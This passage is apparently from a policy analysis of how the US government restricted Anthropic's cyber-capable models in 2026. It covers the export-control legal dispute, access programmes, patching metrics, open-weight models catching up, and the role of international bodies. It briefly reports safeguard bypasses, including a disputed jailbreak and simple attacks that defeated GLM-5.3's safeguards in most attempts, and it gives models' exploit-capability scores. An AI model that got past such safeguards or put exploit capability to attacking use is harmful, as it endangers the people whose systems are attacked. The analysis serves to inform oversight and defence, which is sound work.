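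The government claimed formal authority over Anthropic, saying the law required a licence. No published order required OpenAI to hold back Sol, but the government had practical authority over the company, which had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls normally cover things that leave the country, such as a chip or a file of weights. The June letter applied them to people who send questions to a model on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had to show that the model was something it could control, that the stated danger justified a ban on all foreigners, and that using the model counted as an export.

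Under the Export Administration Regulations, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that new regulations usually need. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The first legal ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit because they are the technology itself. But Commerce named the models as a whole, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any item the models were needed to develop, produce or use. A Biden-era rule had put export controls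 on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

The second ground was a rule on military intelligence. BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Those services could use a model that builds exploits, and Mayer Brown accepts that the concern has a factual basis. But the rule applies only to particular countries, and the letter also covered civilians from others, such as Canada and Germany. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

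The last step is the weakest. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Industry relied on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website when it sent the letter. A separate rule treats the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release either, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS itself explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not reveal it.

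In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to clarify that an agency has a power it may already hold.

The government could reply that enough use of a model amounts to a transfer. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners excludes finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code.

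Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat an answer as controlled technology if it contains information needed for a cyberattack. This would fit the danger much better, but it would justify blocking only those answers, and the letter restricted every answer, including help with a spreadsheet. To justify that, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The government's legal position is therefore fairly strong for access to weights, arguable for particular outputs, and weak for ordinary remote use.

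MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, asked a federal court to overturn the order. Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. It dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* once foreign users regained access, so no judge ruled on the order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that any company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

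### The clearinghouse, the framework and the partner list

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. Under the order, it is responsible for coordinating searches to avoid duplicate work, confirming that reported flaws are real, and deciding which to fix first. This could be very useful, since Anthropic had identified checking and patching as the bottleneck.

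CNBC, however, reported that Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide who gets new models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, two unnamed people told CNBC that officials would have to approve the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official responded that companies take part by choice and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

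Both accounts could be partly true. Approving a list of early users is different from approving a release, and the June order already provided for choosing partners jointly. The denial is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-5.6 Sol from the public until the administration agreed. Anthropic's October rules suggest a more limited role for the government than CNBC's sources described. They provide for joint review with the US government only in the most restricted tier, and the company sets its own target times for decisions in the other two.

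The testing framework was due by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 groups on the left and right asking for the framework to be published. The White House had previewed it for selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The White House had still not published the text when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, or by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

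Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train a model to do well on them. That reason does not apply to the rules for choosing partners, the time limits, or the way to challenge a refusal. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described the trusted partner programme in September as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", and reported widespread confusion about it. A company can check itself against Anthropic's published list of proofs before it applies, but the government has published nothing similar.

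Since then the government has focused on how developers supervise themselves. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which later reports list as SpaceX) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

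On 3 December, the companies and the chairs of the president's AI task force set the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding and reports that the companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors might eventually give officials better evidence than one disputed jailbreak, but none of these deadlines determines who gets access to a restricted model.

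| Step | Date in 2026 | Could a company legally refuse? | Were the terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 2 June | Yes | Yes |
| Licence letter to Anthropic | 12 June | No | Only after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol | June | Apparently, since no published order required it | Only through OpenAI's description |
| Gold Eagle | July | Yes, according to the White House | In part; its role in choosing users is disputed |
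| Testing framework | August | Yes, according to the White House | No, as of 13 October |
| Joint Commitment | 29 September | Yes | Yes |

### Arguments over government control

The government's case begins with security. If a model can break into power stations, the harm falls on people who have no contract with the developer, and protecting them is a government's job. Officials may also know about threats that a company cannot see. A president also answers to voters, who have no say over who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. Even Anthropic accepted part of this argument on the day it shut its models down, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

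Governments can also act fast. Anthropic's models went offline within hours of the letter, sooner than Congress could have passed a law. Bracy quotes a senior official who told Politico that the administration had used export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". But the government was much slower to correct the side effects. Nobody had suggested that American defenders were the danger, yet they waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back.

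Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process and of proportionate remedies. A milder order might have given Anthropic a few days to block the reported method, or required it to switch off Fable's cyber functions and leave the rest running. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the problem, the government had reason to compel it with a binding order, but not to take Fable away from translators and accountants as well.

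Critics object most to the secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, described the approvals as "No law. No process. No oversight." The secrecy weakens the argument from elections, because voters can't judge the choice of partners without knowing the list or the criteria. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party early access before an election and refuse the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out while the list is unpublished. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of American politics, also concludes that approval under the voluntary scheme is compulsory in practice.

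Secrecy is avoidable. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the June order with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published legal powers to demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. The EU can keep a particular test confidential, but anyone can read the rules that allow it.

The scheme may also favour large companies. Those that saw the framework early could prepare for it, and RUSI argues that being called a trusted partner could itself win business. Large developers also face a risk, because each negotiates alone and has reason to please the officials who control its next launch. Anthropic was already in court fighting the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. An order aimed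 only at a company that officials were already fighting was bound to look like punishment, even if they were sincere about the danger. A published rule for every developer would also have protected the government from that suspicion.

The order did lasting damage to trust among allies. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that "a foreign government" had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the shutdown hurt defenders and helped Chinese competitors, and that American policy remained unsettled after the ban ended.

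### What dependent states can do

In August, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey examined what the shutdown means for countries that do not make frontier models. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, they call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states", though some depend on the two producers more than others do. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that producer states have shown they can withdraw it within days, even from allies.

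They conclude from June that an official order can remove a hosted model without notice, and that customers usually have no claim under their contracts, because the provider has not failed and cannot fix the problem. The United States acted without published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. They expect other governments and later administrations to use the same power.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to AI with access to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, at great expense, despite decades of alliance with the United States. They conclude that promises of access are never fully credible, and that AI is a harder case because private companies own the models.

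Few countries can build their own alternative, as Europe did with Galileo. By one estimate, the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, which compounds to a factor of 8 to 43 over three years. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems. Smaller states can still realistically control the computers on which they run models, the data they put in, and the rules for use.

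Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend several partial protections:

- agreements that guarantee access
- domestic computers to run models on
- open-weight models as a fallback
- projects shared with neighbouring countries
- long-term investment in skilled people
- basic security, such as prompt updates and strong passwords

A poor country should prioritize the last of these, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings and no foreign government can withdraw an installed update. An access agreement is worth much less if only the developer signs it. Even if Anthropic had promised a foreign ministry uninterrupted service, it would still have had to obey the US Commerce Department in June. A negotiator should ask the US government for a commitment too, or at least for a notice period and an exemption for hospitals and other essential services.

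Open-weight models offer more protection than they used to. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. The model scored 32% on the ExploitBench test, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. However, it did not gain full control through any of the test's 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so through about 20. It also captured a simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest closed models. A country relying on Kimi K3 in July would have had a capable assistant for defence but been well behind an attacker with the best American model.

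A country can keep using a model it has downloaded, whatever the US or Chinese government decides. But the model will become outdated, and the country needs the producer's permission, or at least its tolerance, to get the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski warned in August that China could restrict future releases, for instance if someone used Chinese models against Chinese interests.

### China's draft export controls

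Two months later, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A bank in Brazil could therefore keep sending questions to a Chinese company's servers, but the company might need a licence to install a restricted model in a Brazilian data centre.

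This is close to the position American officials took in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that moving the technology abroad counts as an export but using it from abroad does not. The Chinese draft is therefore more permissive on remote use than the letter to Anthropic. China also published its list as a proposal, which gave foreign users some warning, while Anthropic's customers had none. The exemption does not guarantee service, since a Chinese company can still close a foreign account, and Beijing could informally press it to do so, much as Washington asked OpenAI to hold back Sol.

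The draft matters more for countries that want to run models themselves. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. If the final rules keep this approach, a country that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it, but Beijing could influence whether that country gets a more capable successor.

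## Measuring results and deciding when to widen access

A developer that restricts a model to give defenders time should publish what the defenders did with that time. The number of flaws found is easiest to collect, but attackers can still use a flaw until somebody has confirmed it, reported it to the software's maintainers and fixed it, and users have installed the fix. A programme should count the flaws at each stage and record how long each stage takes. It should also count the cases of misuse it catches and the legitimate requests it refuses.

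| Measure | Why count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Shows whether the model has anything to offer | Includes false alarms and duplicates |
| Confirmed | Removes false alarms | Reviewers may start with the most convincing reports |
| Reported | The maintainer can now act | An overloaded maintainer may not |
| Fixed | A repair exists | Attackers can study the repair before users have it |
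| Installed | Users are protected | Vendors cannot see every machine |
| Misuse caught | Tests the vetting and monitoring | A low count can mean honest users or weak monitoring |
| Legitimate work refused | Shows what safeguards cost defenders | Users stop asking for things the model refuses |

### Project Glasswing's results

At launch, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixed flaws it could disclose. It published a report after 45 days, on 22 May. According to Anthropic, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic gave examples of flaws the partners had fixed, but no total. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

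Anthropic gave more detail on the over 1,000 open-source projects it had scanned itself. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the latest outside count, from about five months after launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but took the figures from Anthropic's public ledger and dashboard.

| Stage, open-source projects only | 22 May, flaws rated high or critical | About five months after launch, all severities |
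|---|---|---|
| Found, by the model's estimate | 6,202 | 26,153 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752, of which 1,587 were real | Not in Garrity's count |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | About 2,500 |
| Fixed | 75 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard |
| Installed by users | No figure | No figure |

Even by the dashboard's figure, maintainers had fixed only 1.6% of the findings in five months. At the slowest rate considered earlier, 2% a month, they would have fixed almost 10% by then. The comparison is harsh, because many of the findings are minor or unconfirmed, and partners repairing their own code probably did better. But it shows that few repairs to open-source software were finished during the head start.

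The delay comes from work people have to do. Reviewers reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then designs a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic also said in May that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day window for repairs, and that Anthropic misses some patches because maintainers don't announce them. By the time of Garrity's count, the 90-day window had passed for the reports sent by May. There were at least 1,480 of these, of all severities. Even if all 421 fixes were for those reports, maintainers had fixed under 30% of them.

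Companies that fix their own code move much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Many of those flaws may have been easy ones, but the total suggests that the owner's ability to make repairs can matter more than having the strongest model. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund whose first aim is to patch flaws in widely used open-source projects. The grants are credits for using Claude, so they pay for computing rather than a maintainer's time.

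### Disputes over the figures

Garrity found that the ledger's count of fixes did not match the dashboard's, and that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in two large batches. The severity ratings also look too high. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's May report doesn't say who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws, so that total may be inflated too.

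Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence, since withdrawing a report takes much less time than repairing software. The withdrawals make up 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, close to the 8.6% expected if Anthropic's claim is right. That share could rise, because maintainers had yet to settle most of the other findings.

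In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. It makes sense to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but not totals such as how many flaws the partners have fixed or how many users have installed the fixes.

The missing figures on installation matter more now that attackers can use AI to study fixes. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim only had to visit a web page. A programme that counts flaws as fixed without checking whether users have installed the update would record a success during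 the days when users were most exposed.

Anthropic's May, June and August updates gave no figures for misuse caught or legitimate work refused. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any of the first 50 partners misused their access, or whether Anthropic would have noticed if they had.

### What is missing without a comparison group

Glasswing's figures don't show what would have happened without the restricted model. Partners would have found some of the same flaws with public models. The ledger includes 18 disclosed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Mozilla's comparison with Opus 4.6 comes closest to testing this, but it covers different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

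Anthropic could have built a comparison into its June expansion. If some of the new organisations had to wait anyway, it could have chosen at random which ones started first, then compared how many serious flaws each group still had after two months. The result would understate the benefit of access, because waiting organisations also receive partners' repairs to shared software.

A count of flaws found also needs an estimate of how many exist. Suppose the partners find 400 flaws in a program, an independent team finds 200, and 80 are on both lists. The partners found 80 of the team's 200, or 40%, so if the two searches were independent, their 400 would be about 40% of all the flaws:

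estimated total = 400 × 200 ÷ 80 = 1,000

Real searches tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The estimate would still be a better guide than 400 alone to how much an attacker could find.

### How access widened

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations for Glasswing | Each had to meet security requirements |
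| 9 June | Fable 5 for the public | New safeguards blocked dual-use cyber work |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 through Claude Security and partners' products | Users receive patches or alerts and cannot prompt the model directly |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | A newer version, which all three access tiers included from October |
| 6 October | Open applications to the Cyber Verification Program | Vetting, with different safeguards in each tier |
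| November | Mythos 5.2 | A newer version; the October terms already covered "new models moving forward" |

Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after saying that no developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards for a general release. It avoided part of the problem by blocking dual-use cyber work, even for honest users. Three days later, the June export order took the model offline.

Better evidence about the safeguards came in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts but never worked on Anthropic's protected models. The test supports keeping Fable 5 on the market, but it covered only simple attacks and came too late to justify the June release.

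The August step had the clearest reason, because it limited what users could receive. New versions of Mythos widen access without adding users, because everyone already approved can do more. Under the October terms, a member gets the next model automatically, even if it is much better at building exploits than the one Anthropic vetted them for.

Two other developers chose much shorter restrictions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Google made Gemini 4 Argon public on 13 October, 13 days after a limited release to partners, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A short, fixed period is easy for outsiders to check. But a maintainer needs about two weeks to patch one serious flaw, and at a repair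 rate of 10% a month, maintainers would fix only about 5% of the known flaws in that time.

### When the head start ended

A rival model ends the defenders' head start only if attackers can use it freely. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that the lead was "disappearing faster than expected", because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had taken over AISI's simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 and could block dangerous requests. An open-weight model is the more important test because attackers can run it themselves.

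In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched a model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. This result counts against Uren (2026), who argued in June that open-weight progress had already made the debate over Mythos moot, because GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, and Opus 4.6 had been far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits.

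GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview. In late September, about a month after Z.ai published its weights, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Lee and Barry were more cautious in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, Mythos Preview 165 and the best closed models 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so a five-point gap may not mean much.

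The date is clearer for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the full attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, and it refused none of the tasks. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and the networks had no active defenders. Neither model captured the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had.

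The head start that began on 7 April therefore lasted about five months if GLM-5.3 ended it, or seven if Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Either way, the first such model arrived slightly earlier than Anthropic's June forecast had implied.

A measure of general capability would have given a different answer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best closed models overall. A developer should use the lag in the specific capability it restricts, which may be longer or shorter than the overall lag.

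### Moonshot's attempt to limit Kimi

Moonshot tried to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before publishing the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. It then gave each version of the model the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and asked for a working exploit. A version trained with the security-related material succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released version succeeded on 81%.

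*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%. The uncut version therefore gained about 57 points over K3, and the cuts removed a sixth of that gain. Users can also train a downloaded model on the missing material. The method did little to lengthen the head start, but the comparison is valuable because few developers publish one like it.

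Moonshot also said K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limits how far an open release can advance the frontier, but the limit rises as closed models improve.

Restricting a model might slow developers who try to copy it. After K3 did badly at exploits in July, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that Anthropic's filters might have kept exploit skills out of any copy trained on Claude's answers. K3.1 Pro's large improvement weakens that explanation for later models, because Moonshot traced it to its own training on code and security tasks.

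### What the autumn attacks show

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining software built for authorised security tests with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

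The timing of the rise fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but the rise does not show that the restriction failed. The head start was meant to be temporary, so a rise after five months is compatible with a programme that worked. Attackers were also using familiar weaknesses they could have exploited without a model like Mythos. For the same reason, the quiet months before September do not show that the restriction worked. Epoch AI notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests and its launch caused no catastrophe, though its safeguards may have helped prevent one.

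The commentator Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April, because little changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. By the end of October, after a wave of critical flaw disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by this, though he was nervous about it. But defenders had already had almost five months to prepare when GLM-5.3 came out, so a calm September is weak evidence of what would have happened in April.

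Investigators could learn more by recording which model each attacker used, which flaw they targeted, and whether a fix existed. An attack through a resold account in a vetted programme would show that vetting had failed. An attack on a flaw that partners had reported months earlier would show that defenders had time to fix it but did not. A failed attack on a flaw that partners had already fixed would be evidence of protection. An attack through an old weakness or a stolen password would reveal little about whether the restriction worked.

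### A rule for reviewing a restriction

A developer can publish the following rule on the day it restricts a model for its cyber capabilities. The time limits are a judgement based on the 4 to 7 months by which open-weight models lag. Reviewing access every 60 days allows two reviews before the earliest likely end of the head start, while a yearly review would probably come too late.

| Event | What the developer does |
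|---|---|
| Launch | Publishes its reasons, its limits for safeguard failures and wrongful refusals, and an end date six months away |
| Every 60 days | Publishes all seven measures and decides whether to widen, hold or tighten access |
| Outside testers find the safeguards within the published limits, and no serious misuse remains unresolved | Widens access to the next group |
| Someone steals or resells an account, or finds a way to unlock forbidden uses | Closes the account or blocks the function at once, and explains the decision within two weeks |
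| A more capable version is ready | Assesses it separately and gives it its own end date |
| Outside testers find an open-weight model that matches the restricted one on the capability that justified the restriction | Within 30 days, opens the model for defensive work to any organisation whose identity it can verify |
| Six months pass | Releases the model publicly with safeguards, or publishes new evidence for an extension of up to 60 days |

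The published limits might be that testers get past the safeguards in at most 1% of attempts and that the model refuses at most 5% of legitimate requests from approved users. The developer should set these limits before it sees the results. When it widens access, it should start with organisations that can repair their own code, because they add least to the queue of repairs waiting for volunteer maintainers. If that queue is growing, the developer should pay for repairs before it gives more people access to search for flaws.

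An equivalent open-weight model also makes unreported flaws more dangerous, because attackers could use it to find some of them independently. When Garrity counted, more than 23,000 of Anthropic's findings in open-source software had not reached a maintainer. The developer should send maintainers the most serious findings first, with a proposed patch, and offer unconfirmed reports to those who want them. It should also keep monitoring accounts and blocking uses such as ransomware, even if criminals could use the open-weight model instead.

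For Mythos Preview, the rule would have set reviews for 6 June, 5 August and 4 October and an end date of 7 October. Anthropic opened applications at about the same time, on 6 October, but under the rule excluded organisations would have known the date in April. For Mythos 5, AISI's December result covers long simulated attacks but not exploit-building, which was the main reason for restricting the Mythos models. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Anthropic could have an outside tester compare it with Mythos 5 on exploit-building now. If the two models match, Anthropic should open Mythos 5 for defensive work within 30 days and keep a separate end date for Mythos 5.2.

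## What selective access does to international bodies

No international body had a legal right to help choose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. Critics can therefore overstate what these bodies lost when developers began to restrict models, and defenders can dismiss the loss because the bodies had little formal power to begin with. The effect differs between bodies, so it makes sense to assess each one separately. This involves identifying the authority the body already had, deciding what event would show that restriction had changed that authority, and checking whether the event happened and whether it would have happened anyway if the developer had released the model to everyone.

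### What authority each body had

The UN General Assembly created two of these bodies in 2025 with resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess evidence in an annual report and shorter thematic briefs. Their findings may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Neither body can make rules or require a developer to hand anything over.

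The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) quotes a clause of the resolution that confines both bodies to the non-military domain. This puts part of the subject outside their remit. For example, the National Security Agency, which decides which models the US government should review, belongs to the Defense Department.

The network of national AI institutes, which includes AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, began in November 2024 as a forum for technical cooperation. Members share methods and run joint tests, but membership does not give them the right to test a company's model. The leading developers let AISI test their models voluntarily, and AISI matters internationally because other governments use its findings.

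Only the EU's AI Office has legal power over developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the Office. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Office's main powers: to demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). Article 92 expressly mentions API and source code access. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

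| Body | Founding text | Formal authority | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Resolution 79/325 | To assess evidence | Evidence that companies and testers choose to publish |
| UN Global Dialogue | Resolution 79/325 | To host discussion | Governments willing to act on what they discuss |
| Network of AI institutes | Mission statement of November 2024 | None over developers | The consent of developers and, in practice, of their home government |
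| EU AI Office | AI Act | To demand, evaluate, correct and fine | Models that fall within the act, and staff able to test them |

### What would show a change

Critics of restricting access give four reasons it might weaken these bodies, and defenders give three replies. Each claim implies something an outsider could observe.

| Claim | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Restriction withholds evidence | A body learns less, or learns later, about a restricted model than about a public one |
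| A supplier club replaces the body | Governments take to the club a question they used to take to the body |
| Dependent states stay quiet | A government criticises a developer or its home government less once it has access |
| Private choice becomes the precedent | Officials and other developers treat one company's rules as the standard |
| Reply: a body with no regulatory power loses none | Its findings stay as well informed and as widely used as before |
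| Reply: restriction buys time for agreement | States settle something during the head start that they had not settled before |
| Reply: exclusion raises demand for common rules | Excluded states propose such rules, give exclusion as the reason, and commit money or votes |

### The UN panel's account of Mythos

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, 12 weeks after Project Glasswing began. A passage on Mythos describes the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug and the model's score on CyberGym. It also covers a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program used worldwide to process video. Automated tools had run the flawed code 5 million times without catching the problem. The panel says security fixes in Firefox rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. It calls this a 1,000% surge, although those figures imply an increase of at least 1,300%.

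The panel cites Anthropic's launch announcement and an article by Mozilla's engineers as evidence of what the model did. Neither source is independent, because Anthropic made the model and Mozilla was using it as a partner. AISI had published its own test of Mythos Preview in April, but the passage doesn't mention it. Restriction therefore explains only part of the panel's reliance on Anthropic. Panel members had no right to use the model and repeat the search of OpenBSD, but they could have cited the one public government test. They chose CyberGym instead, on which top models already scored too close together to distinguish.

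The panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also notes that developers define the thresholds at which they restrict a model, with no standard evaluation or outside verification. Both complaints apply to public models too. Anyone can query a public model, but its developer still decides whether outsiders see the internal tests, the training data or a version without safeguards.

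A separate obstacle is that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the panel. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to every government in April, most would have had nobody who could test it seriously. They would still have benefited from wider access, because universities and companies elsewhere could have tested the model and published their findings.

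The panel did not say whether Anthropic was right to restrict the model, and its mandate discourages it from doing so. It wrote that the episode showed the "decisive role" of developers and exposed gaps in international governance. It also described the recipients as a "select coalition of global organizations", although the 11 outside partners that Anthropic named at launch all had their headquarters in the United States. That wording is close to how a company would describe its own programme, and a government with no partners in its country would probably have described the recipients differently.

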